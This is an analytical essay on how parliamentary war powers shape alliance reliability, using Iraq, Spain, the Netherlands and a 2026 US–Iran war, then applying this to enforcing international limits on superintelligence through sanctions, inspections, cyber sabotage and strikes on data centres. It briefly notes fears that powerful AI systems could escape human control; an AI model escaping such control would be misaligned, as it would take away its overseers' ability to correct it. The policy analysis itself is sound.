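The dispute has continued since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, published by IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, starts with NATO's eastern members. Although President Biden had pledged to defend all NATO territory, Poland raised its military budget by 60 per cent and asked to host American nuclear weapons, and Latvia brought back conscription. These governments acted as if they did not fully trust the promise, but they might have done much the same even if they had, because Russian troops could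 reach them long before American reinforcements could.

### Parliaments and the invasion of Iraq

No treaty obliged anyone to invade Iraq in 2003, so that war shows what governments do when they are free to refuse. In *»Kriegsspielverderber«?* (roughly, "Spoilers of the war game"), Dieterich, Hummel and Marschall compared 25 European democracies (the 15 members of the European Union and the ten states about to join). In a January 2003 survey, at least 60 per cent of people in each country, and over 80 per cent in most, opposed taking part without a UN mandate. Differences in public opinion could therefore explain little of the difference in what governments did.

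The three German researchers sorted the parliaments into five classes by their power over military deployments in early 2003. They ranked each country's involvement from January to April of that year by how expensive and dangerous it was. The table shows the number of countries in each combination of class and rank.

| Parliament's power | Ground combat troops | Air and naval forces | Troops behind the lines | Logistical help only | No help |
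|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full veto | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Veto with exceptions | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Veto only afterwards | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right to be informed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Less than that | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Britain and Poland, the two countries that sent ground combat troops, had weak parliaments in this respect. More generally, in 113 of the 147 pairs of countries that differ in both parliamentary power and involvement, the country with the stronger parliament was less involved, and in the other 34 it was more involved. This gives a gamma, a measure of association, of (34 − 113) / 147, or −0.54. It would be zero if parliamentary power made no difference. According to Dieterich and colleagues, chance would produce a pattern this strong about once in 200 times.

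Neutrality explains only a little of this pattern. Austria, Finland, Malta and Sweden all belonged to no military alliance and gave no help. But when the six countries that were neither in NATO nor about to join are left out, the country with the stronger parliament was still less involved in 58 of the remaining 79 pairs.

The evidence is weaker on whether a country sends forces at all, which is what allies care about most. Only six of the 25 countries did, including one of the 11 with a full veto (Lithuania) and five of the other 14. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. A veto also doesn't prevent a deployment if parliament agrees with the government. Denmark's parliament, for example, approved a deployment that most Danes opposed.

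The results also depend on which months the table covers. It lists Italy and the Netherlands as giving only logistical help, but both sent soldiers to Iraq after the invasion. A parliament that keeps its country out of an invasion may agree to join the occupation a few months later.

In *Bringing democracy back in* (2015), the same researchers again concluded that countries with strong parliamentary war powers were significantly less involved, though they acknowledged that several puzzles remained. Their policy paper, *Strengthening Parliamentary "War Powers" in Europe* (2008), describes the veto as an "emergency brake" that parliaments would use only when the public is overwhelmingly against a war. If so, a partner with a strong parliament may be dependable in popular wars, but an ally could learn little from that record about how the partner would act in an unpopular one.

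### Why governments rarely lose a vote

Falk Ostermann and about 20 colleagues have collected the largest set of parliamentary votes on military missions. Their *Parliamentary Deployment Votes Database Version 3* (2021) covers 1,022 votes between August 1990 and December 2019. *Introducing the Parliamentary Deployment Votes Database* (2023), by Ostermann and Wolfgang Wagner, describes how 301 parties in 21 countries voted. The number of votes per year rose during the 1990s and then stayed at about 40 to 50. Support for missions has grown over time.

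A party's support for military action depends on its ideology as well as on whether it is in government. Support is lowest on the radical left, higher among greens and social democrats, and highest among liberals, conservatives and Christian democrats. Radical-right parties fall between the centre and the radical left. An ally can therefore learn something about how a future vote will go by looking at which parties are in the coalition, even before the government proposes anything.

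No one seems to have published the share of these votes that governments lose. It must be small, because scholars know the famous defeats by name. The unbroken records of approval in Germany and France also suggest this.

We can infer little from this about how strong the vetoes are, because governments avoid votes they expect to lose. Suppose a government gains *B* from winning a vote, loses *L* from a defeat, and thinks it will win with probability *p*. Holding the vote is worthwhile if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *L*/(*B* + *L*). If a defeat hurts four times as much as a win helps, the government has to be more than 80 per cent sure of winning.

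In a hypothetical example, allies make 100 requests. The government has a 98 per cent chance of winning the vote on 60 of them, a 70 per cent chance on 25 and a 20 per cent chance on 15. It holds votes only on the first 60 and loses about one, so the recorded defeat rate is 2 per cent. If it had held all 100 votes, it would have lost about 21. Because of the veto, the government turns down the other 40 requests without a vote, although parliament would have approved about half of them.

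The votes that take place are not a fair sample of the votes that could have taken place, which statisticians call a selection problem. A government that could predict its parliament's vote perfectly would never lose one, however strong the veto. A recorded defeat, like Erdoğan's in 2003 or Cameron's in 2013, is therefore mainly evidence that the government misjudged how parliament would vote.

Dieterich and colleagues avoided part of this problem by counting what countries did in Iraq instead of how parliaments voted, so their table includes governments that quietly stayed out. But they could not tell which governments feared their parliaments and which disliked the war, and the experiments on politicians and public opinion can only suggest how large that fear might be.

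### Leaving Iraq early

After the invasion, the United States needed its partners to stay. Tago (2009), in *When Are Democratic Friends Unreliable?*, studied 37 states that had troops in the coalition occupying Iraq, 16 of which withdrew on their own before the mission ended. He recorded each country's situation month by month and used a Cox model, a statistical method for studying how soon something happens. In its simplest form, the rate at which countries leave is

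h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the ordinary rate of leaving at time t, x is a circumstance such as a coming election, and β measures the effect of x. If e^β is 3, countries with an election coming leave at three times the ordinary rate.

Tago found that national elections made countries leave sooner. A leader whose challenger opposed the deployment could deprive the challenger of that issue by bringing the troops home, even at the risk of annoying the US government. Neither a change of leader after an election nor parliament's legal control over the use of force predicted when countries left.

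Parliamentary powers mattered for joining the invasion but not for leaving the occupation. One possible reason is that governments with strong parliaments had to find support before they sent anyone. That support would have helped them stay, while parliament's power to end the mission would have made it easier to leave. If the two effects were about equal, they would cancel out in Tago's results.

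Mello (2019), in *Paths towards coalition defection*, studied leaders instead of countries. He counted 51 leaders from 29 democracies whose countries took part between March 2003 and the end of 2008, 18 of whom announced an early withdrawal. He looked for combinations of conditions that go together with an outcome, and scored each leader from 0 to 1 on every condition. Gordon Brown, for example, scores only 0.6 as a new leader because he replaced Tony Blair without an election.

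Different combinations of conditions led democracies to withdraw early from Iraq. A new leader led to early withdrawal only when the government was left-wing and no election was approaching. Many leaders who withdrew troops were the ones who had sent them, and they had no election coming soon. Mello thinks they wanted to get rid of an unpopular issue well before the next campaign. Casualties and the size of a country's contribution also mattered more than earlier research had suggested.

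Tago's and Mello's findings about elections can be reconciled, because elections can hasten withdrawals without causing most of them. Mello, following Tago, counted an election as approaching if it was at most two months away, and two months is about 4 per cent of a four-year term. Even if leaders were five times as likely to withdraw in those months as at other times, about 82 per cent of withdrawals would still happen outside them.

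The evidence on new leaders is mixed. Pilster, Böhmelt and Tago, in *Political Leadership Changes and the Withdrawal from Military Coalition Operations, 1946–2001*, argued that new leaders may have different goals or interpret the same information differently, and are less tied to a policy they did not start. Mello reports that they found changes of leader made withdrawal more likely. Other studies in his review found that democracies keep their alliance commitments despite such changes. This may be because a treaty that several parties have supported for decades is more likely to survive an election than an expedition that one prime minister chose to join.

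A domestic veto can also keep soldiers in a war. When Romania's government wanted to leave Iraq, the country's Supreme Defence Council voted the plan down. Mello still counts Romania as an early withdrawal, because he studied what leaders decided rather than when the soldiers came home.

### Spain in 2004

The Spanish Socialists had opposed the Iraq war from the start. Their leader, José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, promised to bring home Spain's roughly 1,300 soldiers unless the UN took charge by the end of June 2004. He won the election on 14 March and ordered the withdrawal on 18 April, as soon as his government took office, without waiting for the deadline. Honduras and the Dominican Republic, whose soldiers served in a brigade with the Spanish, announced within days that they would leave too.

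Zapatero was a new left-wing leader with almost a full term ahead of him, which is exactly Mello's combination. The case also fits Martin's theory. Aznar had joined the coalition without the main opposition party's support, so Spain's commitment lasted only as long as his party stayed in power.

Zapatero had made his promise in public, so American officials had plenty of warning. Lipson would count that as an advantage of dealing with a democracy. But most polls before the Madrid bombings had pointed to a victory for Aznar's party, so knowing the Socialists' plans was not enough to predict what Spain would do.

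Parliament's war powers did not affect the outcome. Even a law like Germany's would have made no difference in April 2004, because it requires consent to send soldiers but not to bring them home. The only way to make such a withdrawal less likely would have been to include the Socialists in the original decision, and they would probably have refused.

### The Netherlands in 2010

The Dutch had not promised to stay in Uruzgan, though their departure is often treated as a case of an ally giving up early. They went in 2006 for two years. In late 2007 the government extended the mission and said that the Netherlands would give up its leading role in the province in 2010. The cabinet fell in February 2010 over a NATO request to stay another year with a smaller training force.

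By the standard Leeds applied to treaties, the Netherlands kept its commitment and declined to make another. NATO officials had hoped it would make one, but they knew from the end date when they would need to find other troops.

In October 2009 a majority of Dutch MPs, including two of the three governing parties, had also passed a motion against extending the mission. It did not bind the government, but it showed Balkenende that he would struggle to get an extension through parliament even if he could hold his cabinet together.

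The timing is consistent with Tago's argument about elections. The Netherlands had local elections scheduled for 3 March, 11 days after the cabinet fell, and Labour had been doing badly in the polls. In the general election that June, Labour lost only three seats, while Balkenende's Christian Democrats fell from 41 to 21. Many other issues influenced that election, so it is weak evidence that voters rewarded Labour for leaving Afghanistan.

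Mello cites Jason Davidson, who found that departure becomes "just a matter of time" once the opposition and the public both want it. The Dutch case suggests that a governing party can take the place of the opposition. Labour had shared responsibility for the mission in Uruzgan, which might have kept it loyal, but it had publicly fixed the date for leaving and could not easily accept another extension.

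American and Australian forces took over from the Dutch on 1 August 2010. In January 2011 a new Dutch government won parliament's support for a mission to train police in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan. As in Turkey in 2003, politicians who had refused one kind of help accepted another within months.

### Congress and the war on Iran

In 2026 both chambers of the American Congress voted to stop the war on Iran, and the war continued.

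Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over President Nixon's veto, after years of fighting in Vietnam. Its stated aim is to ensure that the "collective judgment" of Congress and the president applies to sending forces into hostilities and keeping them there. The resolution limits operations without congressional approval to 60 days, which the president can extend by up to 30 days if the forces need that time to withdraw safely. Congress can also order the forces home earlier through a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and the president does not sign.

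Dieterich and colleagues noted in 2008 that presidents have always disputed this law and tend to evade it, and that the Supreme Court had avoided ruling on whether it is constitutional. But in a 1983 immigration case, the Court held that Congress cannot bind the executive through a vote the president cannot veto. Most lawyers think this leaves a concurrent resolution without legal force. Congress can pass a joint resolution instead, but the president can veto it, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

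The 60-day period for the war on Iran ended around the beginning of May. A conditional ceasefire had started by then, which made it easier to argue that the hostilities were over. In early June the House of Representatives passed a resolution to end the war, with support from four Republicans, and on 23 June the Senate approved it by 50 to 48.

Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, reported that the two chambers had never before both passed a resolution directing a president to remove forces from hostilities under the 1973 law. This probably refers only to resolutions that do not go to the president, since both chambers passed a joint resolution on Iran in 2020, which Trump vetoed, as he had the one on Yemen. Zengerle expected the June 2026 vote to remain largely symbolic as well.

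The Senate majority was also fragile. At a lunch with Republican senators the next day, Trump called those who had voted for the resolution "losers". One of them, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, told him that a war meant to last four weeks had lasted four months. Cassidy had already lost his party's nomination after Trump endorsed an opponent, so he had little left to fear. But after the White House privately gave him the briefing he had asked for, he changed his vote when the Senate voted again late at night before its recess. If every other vote had stayed as it was on 23 June, his switch would have produced a tie of 49 to 49, and a tied resolution fails.

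The United States resumed its air strikes in July. *House again passes resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (Jalonick, 2026) reported that the House voted again on 23 July, by 214 to 208, to require congressional approval for the war. By then 18 American service members had died, and the defence secretary put the cost so far at $37.5 billion. Trump insisted that the new strikes were not a return to war. In mid-September the House voted for a third time to end the war, according to *US House votes for a third time to end the Iran war* (Euronews, 2026).

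These majorities were far too small to override a veto. With the July turnout, opponents of the war would have needed 282 votes in the House, 68 more than they had. In the Senate, they would have needed 66 of the 98 votes cast in June, 16 more than they had.

Electoral pressure also worked differently on Republicans in Congress than on the leaders Tago studied. Most Americans disapproved of how Trump was handling Iran, but about six in ten Republicans thought the war had been worth fighting. Republican members who first had to win a primary had more to fear from those voters, and from Trump, than from the general public. So even when a war is unpopular nationally, most of the legislators who could stop it can be safe supporting it.

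Congress's power over money is stronger. In June the administration was expected to ask for tens of billions of dollars to pay for the war, and a simple majority in either chamber could refuse. But a president can often keep fighting for some time with money Congress has already granted, and few members want to be accused of denying supplies to soldiers in combat.

A legislature's power to stop a military mission depends heavily on what happens if it does nothing. A German mandate expires unless a majority renews it. An American president who disregards the 60-day limit can continue until two-thirds of each chamber vote to stop him or a majority cuts off the money. Opposition from 51 per cent of legislators would end a German mission but did not stop the American air strikes. Congress was in a stronger position over Syria in 2013 because Obama asked for its approval before acting, and members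 could withhold it.

This makes the United States a steadier partner for an ally that wants it to keep fighting. It also means that countries that fear entrapment, including those that have lent the United States bases, cannot rely on Congress to end a war their own voters want to leave.

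## Which steps in enforcing AI limits would need a vote

No state has yet used force to make another comply with limits on AI, so there are no past votes to study. But several groups have published enforcement plans, with steps ranging from export controls to air strikes on data centres. The rules in Turkey, Britain and Germany show roughly which of these steps a parliament could stop.

### Three plans for enforcement

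*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) expects great powers to sabotage any rival project that comes close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. It calls the expected standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's AI chief.

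Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that begins with espionage and moves on to covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with training data or hackers make chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then physical attacks on the same targets, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

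MAIM needs neither a treaty nor allies, since a single capable rival can disable a project. That may be why the chapter on deterrence doesn't discuss who inside a state would have to approve an attack. This omission matters because Hendrycks and colleagues argue that deterrence works only if each side's readiness to attack is common knowledge. A government that expects its rival's legislature or allies to hesitate has reason to doubt that readiness. The problem is small for covert sabotage by the United States or China but much larger for an open attack by several democracies.

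The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would track AI chips, restrict research and forbid anyone to train an AI system with more than 10²⁴ operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. Some models of 2025 had already used several times that amount.

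Article XII of the draft would let members take "Protective Actions" against anyone, member or not, if there were credible evidence that they were building superintelligence or about to start. These actions include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, members would first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

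MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) presents the agreement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. But the draft only weakly obliges members to help one another. Members "may" take Protective Actions, and when another member acts against an outsider, they must either assist its reasonable measures or not impede them. A government whose parliament refused to send aircraft could therefore comply by not impeding those measures.

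The articles on inspections, disputes and Protective Actions in MIRI's draft contain no clause on parliamentary consent. Some older defence treaties do have one. The law firm White & Case (2026) points out that the American treaties of the 1950s with Australia, New Zealand and South-East Asian states leave each member's response to its constitutional processes and political will, so a member can lawfully send no military help. MIRI's draft gives its members the same freedom by using the word "may", but its procedures are faster, measured in hours and days.

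Under a third approach, middle powers would form a coalition without waiting for the superpowers. It would take effect once its members had a fifth of the world's population and economic output. Members would restrict trade with states that stayed outside, then add sanctions up to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would claim a right of self-defence, even against a superpower. Agreed red lines would trigger each penalty, and all members would act together so that none faced retaliation alone.

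Domestic vetoes threaten this plan most directly. If five parliaments each had a 90 per cent chance of approving a penalty and decided independently, all five would approve it only 59 per cent of the time. In practice they would watch one another, which makes it more likely that all five agree, but also that several refuse together. The public outline of the plan doesn't explain how members would win their votes in time.

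### From export controls to air strikes

The table shows which steps would need a vote in parliament. War-powers rules require some of these votes, and ordinary rules on treaties and legislation require others.

| Step | Turkey | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips and chip-making equipment | No | No | No |
| Sanctions | No | Yes, soon after new regulations take effect | No |
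| Inspections on the country's own soil | Yes, on the treaty | Yes, on a law giving inspectors access | Yes, on the treaty |
| Cyber sabotage | Probably not | No | Yes, if soldiers do damage |
| Stopping ships on the high seas | Yes | No, though MPs might expect a debate | Yes |
| Lending bases | Yes | No | No |
| Air strikes on data centres | Yes | By convention, with exceptions | Yes |

Governments have the most freedom when they use economic measures. Turkey's trade ministry halted all trade with Israel in 2024 without a vote. German ministers can restrict exports by ordinance, though the Bundestag has four months to demand its repeal. This power is useful because German companies make the lasers and mirrors in the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips. EU sanctions don't need a Bundestag vote either, but any of the 27 member governments can block them.

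British ministers can impose sanctions immediately, but new regulations lapse after 28 days, not counting recesses, unless both Houses of Parliament approve them. Sanctions that carry out a UN decision don't need this approval. Parliament therefore has more legal control over freezing a foreign company's bank account than over a military strike on its data centre.

Under MIRI's draft, a country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, and could face up to 20 such inspections a year. A parliament could not vote on each inspection, so it would have to consent to them in advance when it approved the treaty. This is not entirely new, since MIRI's team modelled the inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which all three countries have joined. Parliaments might find it harder to accept the clause on amendments, which take effect when the coalition's Executive Council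 agrees. At first the council's only members would be the United States and China, so they could tighten the limits on German or Turkish companies without asking either country's government.

In Germany, whether cyber sabotage needs a vote depends on who does it and whether it causes damage. Turkey's constitution requires a vote to send troops to a foreign country, and a soldier who attacks a network from Ankara has not been sent abroad. A Turkish court might read the requirement more broadly, but nobody seems to have tested this.

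Even stopping a ship that carries smuggled chips would need a vote in two of the three capitals. The Turkish parliament has authorised naval patrols against pirates in the Gulf of Aden since 2009, and the Bundestag approved German participation in Irini, the EU mission that enforces the arms embargo on Libya. To board a ship lawfully, a warship with a mandate usually also needs the consent of the state where the ship is registered. In November 2020, German sailors on the Irini mission boarded a Turkish freighter, the *Roseline A*, and broke off their search when Turkey objected.

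Whether a step needs a vote does not depend simply on how violent it is. A German frigate needs a Bundestag mandate to search a container, but American bombers do not need one to take off from a German runway and destroy a data centre.

### A hypothetical request with ten days' notice

Suppose American intelligence finds a state outside the treaty preparing a forbidden training run. Washington asks Turkey, Britain and Germany for three things within ten days: the use of an air base, a joint cyber operation against the data centre's cooling system, and a squadron of strike aircraft.

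The Turkish government would need parliament's approval for both the base and the aircraft, and it could put them in a single motion, as it did in 2003. The 2003 motion took four days to reach a vote, so ten days is long enough. The government might try to avoid a vote on the base by arguing that a treaty required it to help. The president could probably agree to the cyber operation without parliament's approval.

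In London, ministers could approve the use of the base and the cyber operation on the first day. It is harder to predict whether sending aircraft would need a vote. Theresa May and Rishi Sunak both ordered strikes without one, citing the need for speed. A prime minister with ten days' notice would find that argument hard to make, because the Commons can meet within two days. The House of Commons Library's test also supports holding a vote, since a raid that allies have planned for more than a week is plainly premeditated.

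The German chancellor could let the Americans use their bases in Germany without a vote in parliament, but the aircraft would need a parliamentary mandate. In the contested and urgent cases since 1998, the Bundestag voted between one and nine days after the government submitted its motion. If the cabinet took four days to agree on a text, MPs would have six days to vote on it. The same motion could cover the cyber operation if German soldiers were to carry it out, but mentioning the cooling system in a public text would ruin the operation. Berlin would more likely offer intelligence and leave the attack to others.

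| Request | Ankara | London | Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air base | Vote needed | No vote needed | No vote needed |
| Joint cyber operation | Probably no vote | No vote needed | Vote needed if German soldiers do damage |
| Strike aircraft | Vote needed | Vote expected, but not legally required | Vote needed |

The Americans could use British and German runways within a day or two, but they would have to wait for at least one public debate if they wanted other countries to send aircraft and share the risk and the blame.

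The target could follow that debate too, and six days' warning would give it time to copy the partly trained model elsewhere. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which an ordinary 10-gigabit connection could transfer in under half an hour. Thousands of servers are much harder to move, and the target probably couldn't move them in six days, so an attack after a vote could still delay the project.

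### Why consent would be hard to win

Members of parliament would first want to know how a violation could be confirmed. According to Scher and colleagues, satellites can spot a data centre with more than 10,000 of their reference chips by its size, electrical substation and heat. But they think inspectors would at first need physical access to the chips to verify how they are being used. From outside, a data centre carrying out a forbidden training run could look much like one running a popular chatbot.

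Showing that the system was dangerous would be harder still. Scher and colleagues argue that researchers have no reliable way to predict when an AI system will develop dangerous abilities. An intelligence service judging a rival's secret model would have even less evidence than the model's developers, and its government would have to persuade MPs who remember that the weapons Iraq was said to have were never found. Even after hundreds of people were killed in Damascus in 2013, the Labour Party asked for compelling evidence of who had killed them.

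*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues for deterrence and cooperation instead of a race. It treats deterrence as especially important if substantive evidence points to an imminent catastrophe or to a rival about to gain a decisive advantage. That is a reasonable standard for a parliament, but the evidence might emerge only after it is too late to act.

Whether there is time for a vote depends on the size of the training run. An H100, the chip MIRI uses as its yardstick, is rated at 989 trillion operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, 10,000 of them would reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three days, so the run could be over before the Bundestag voted. A run a thousand times larger, on 100,000 chips, would take almost ten months, which is enough time for several votes. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the number of operations needed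 for a given ability to a third each year. If that continued, a run producing the same ability as the ten-month run, on the same chips, would take a little over three months a year later.

To stop a short training run, governments would have to ask for consent while the other government was still assembling its chips. MPs would then be voting on what that government intended to do with the chips, which is even harder to prove than what it is doing.

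The legal case is also weak. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues cite it and argue that the speed and scale of the threat may require states to act first. Many lawyers accept force against an attack that is about to happen, but training an AI system is not an attack, and its owners may not intend one. Members of a coalition could agree among themselves to treat it as one, but their agreement would not remove the Charter rights of a state that never joined.

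This would matter most in Germany, where the Basic Law's limits apply even if the Bundestag agrees. MIRI's coalition might formally qualify as a system of collective security, though its clause permitting first strikes on non-members is an obvious reason to doubt it. In Turkey, opponents could repeat President Sezer's 2003 argument that the constitution allows foreign troops only for an action with international legitimacy.

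Retaliation would be a stronger concern than it was over Syria or even Iran, because the two countries with the most advanced AI projects, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. A partner that only let others use its airbase would be at risk too, as Britain was in 2026 when Iran fired missiles at Diego Garcia. If the United States broke the limits, Germany and Britain would have to act against a country with forces on their soil.

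*Against racing to AGI* adds that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Enforcement would also shift from sabotage, which Britain can carry out without a vote and Turkey probably can too, to missile strikes, which need a vote in both Turkey and Germany.

### What could make it easier

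A treaty with a numerical limit would make violations easier to prove. MIRI's draft presumes that anyone who trains AI beyond its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so its members would not have to prove what the system could do or what its owners wanted. Inspections would help even more, because everyone could see if a member country still refused to let inspectors in after the 24 hours had passed. Ministers would then not have to ask MPs to trust a secret report.

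The sequence in the draft might also reassure hesitant members. A government that could show it had already tried an inspection, sanctions and the UN would meet most of the demands that British MPs made over Syria in 2013. But a state could use each stage to gain time.

A broken treaty would probably also lead some voters to support enforcement. In experiments by Tomz and Weeks, Americans were more willing to defend an ally partly because they thought a country should be fair and keep its word. People might feel the same about punishing a state that had promised to stop and then cheated. But those respondents were reading about a country under attack, whereas a forbidden training run would not yet have harmed anyone, and a state that never signed the treaty would not have broken a promise.

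An actual disaster would make the greatest difference. If a state's AI system had disabled hospitals or power grids abroad, governments could argue that they were responding to an attack, and Germany's exception for imminent danger might apply. Votes would be much easier to win, but the plan to prevent a catastrophe would have had to wait until a smaller one had occurred.

Alarm without a disaster could have the opposite effect. Gallup found in 2025 that 39 per cent of Americans supported and 48 per cent opposed developing weapons that use AI to act autonomously. Support rose to 53 per cent when respondents were asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first. Voters who fear a rival's AI may therefore want their own country to build a better one, making joint restraint harder to achieve.

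### Support for limits is not support for force

Recent American polls show broad unease about AI. In October 2026, 64 per cent of Americans thought it was developing too fast (Bull, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Later that month, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) described a study in which over half of voters opposed letting companies build superintelligence. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73 per cent were concerned that AI might threaten human survival and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But people worried more about humans using AI to harm others than about AI itself.

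Polls give different pictures of how strict Americans want the limits to be. In September, 68 per cent of American voters backed a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). A poll that month in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Some people may take "pause" to mean slowing down, and a question about a particular bill can attract support that a general question does not. It is safer to conclude that most Americans want some limits than that they want a ban.

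Members of both legislatures have proposed bills on the subject, which Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, connects to growing fears in the United States and Britain that powerful systems will escape human control. On 29 January, the House of Lords had already debated an international moratorium. Speaking in *Superintelligent AI*, Clement-Jones (2026) regretted that Britain had not followed the example of the Warnock committee, whose report in the 1980s led to legal limits on research with human embryos.

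The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government thinks the bill is the wrong approach. ControlAI, a campaign group, wrote the text. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law. Sobel claims that over 125 parliamentarians support binding rules on the most powerful AI, but they are still a small part of the two Houses.

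Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, reported that Lake, an MP from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, planned to use a debate on 26 October to call for restrictions at home and an international agreement. Three weeks later Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described an upcoming debate as the first on the subject, so the October debate may have been postponed.

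These initiatives mostly concern what companies may do at home and what governments should negotiate abroad. The first purpose listed in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is to prevent the development of superintelligence within the United Kingdom. The letter to Burnham calls for "a coalition of the willing", a phrase many people associate with the invasion of Iraq, but asks him to build one through diplomacy and Britain's 2027 G20 presidency.

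An amendment that Sobel has promoted uses language closer to that of war. Its definition of superintelligence, quoted in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, includes the ability to compromise national security and "upend international stability". If the amendment became law, ministers might later cite this definition to argue that a foreign project threatened Britain, but the law would not authorise them to attack the project.

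Some of the strongest supporters of limits on AI also strongly support limits on war. John McDonnell signed the letter to Burnham and backed Jeremy Corbyn's bill to give MPs a vote on foreign use of British bases. Sanders sponsored the 2019 resolution to end American support for the war in Yemen. Other signatories, including Conservatives, may be more willing to use force. A majority for a ban could easily split over how to enforce it, and parties on the left might leave first because they are the least likely to vote for military missions.

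No pollster appears to have asked whether people would support bombing a foreign data centre to stop superintelligence, or lending a base to an ally that wanted to. Polls on AI limits are a poor substitute, because a shared aim often doesn't produce support for a war. Merz wanted to keep nuclear weapons from Iran as much as Trump did, and most Germans still opposed the war. The AI polls also covered only Americans, while the votes most likely to delay an operation would take place in Ankara and Berlin.

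A survey could test this by describing the same request each time but varying whether the target had broken a treaty, whether it had nuclear weapons and whether an ally or the UN was asking. Until someone runs one, a government considering whether to promise aircraft has to guess how its voters would react. Politicians have underestimated public support for using force before, so some might refuse a request their voters would have accepted.

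## Can parliaments give their consent in advance?

A parliament can approve help for an ally months or years before the ally needs it. In a crisis, the government can then act as soon as it decides to. But legislators have to vote before they know the facts, so it matters a lot how much they approve and how easily they can withdraw their approval.

### What each form of consent binds

A state that ratifies a treaty accepts an obligation under international law. The treaty often also needs an implementing law, for example to let foreign inspectors into a private factory, and legislators can use that law to limit how far the state complies. The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but the implementing law that Congress passed the following year lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

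A parliament can consent in advance through a standing mandate, which authorises a specified operation for a fixed period, as Germany's Red Sea mandate does. It can also make its authorisation depend on a request from the ally, which prevents the government from joining a war without being asked.

| Form of consent | What it settles | What it leaves open | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty with implementing law | The state owes its ally help, and officials get the powers named in the law | Usually the kind of help, and any vote on troops | Withdraw after the notice period, or repeal the law |
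| Standing mandate | The government may carry out a described operation | Whether the government uses it | Let it expire, or revoke it where the law allows |
| Authorisation on request | The government may help once the ally asks | Whether the ally asks and the government agrees | Repeal it, or let it expire if it has an end date |

Only the treaty obliges the state to act. The other two permit the government to act, so a government that has changed its mind can still decline to take part.

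A government can still delay allied action after parliament has consented in advance. In October 2014 the Turkish parliament, which had been an obstacle for the United States in 2003, voted by 298 to 98 for a one-year mandate to send troops into Iraq and Syria and to admit foreign forces. The United States wanted to bomb Islamic State from the İncirlik air base, but the Turkish government held out for nine months while it pressed for a safe zone in northern Syria. It opened the base in July 2015 without a new parliamentary vote.

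### Egypt's offer to Saudi Arabia

On 26 October 2026, Egypt's parliament voted to help defend Saudi Arabia if asked, the clearest recent case of advance consent that depends on an ally's request. According to Ya Libnan's *Egyptian Parliament approves military support for Saudi Arabia* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, at least two-thirds of the chamber voted yes in a closed session, without a published tally. Nobody had announced a formal Saudi request for troops.

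The authorisation covers "all necessary measures" to help Saudi Arabia defend itself. Tabikha (2026), in *Egypt's parliament authorises El Sisi to send troops to defend Saudi Arabia*, notes that it leaves the timing and scope of any deployment to the president. Sisi said that Egypt would defend Saudi territory and would not attack Yemen. A regional official told the Associated Press that Egypt would send air defence systems and aircraft but would not send ground troops to Yemen, as ABC News' *Egypt's parliament authorizes military support for Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports. Parliament's statement mentions defending Saudi territory and sovereignty but does not specify any forces. The more detailed limits come from speeches and an anonymous briefing, so Sisi could change them on his own.

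The Egyptian Social Democratic Party said its 11 members would abstain because they knew too little about the mission's objectives, scope, duration and costs. A German government has to include much the same information in its motion.

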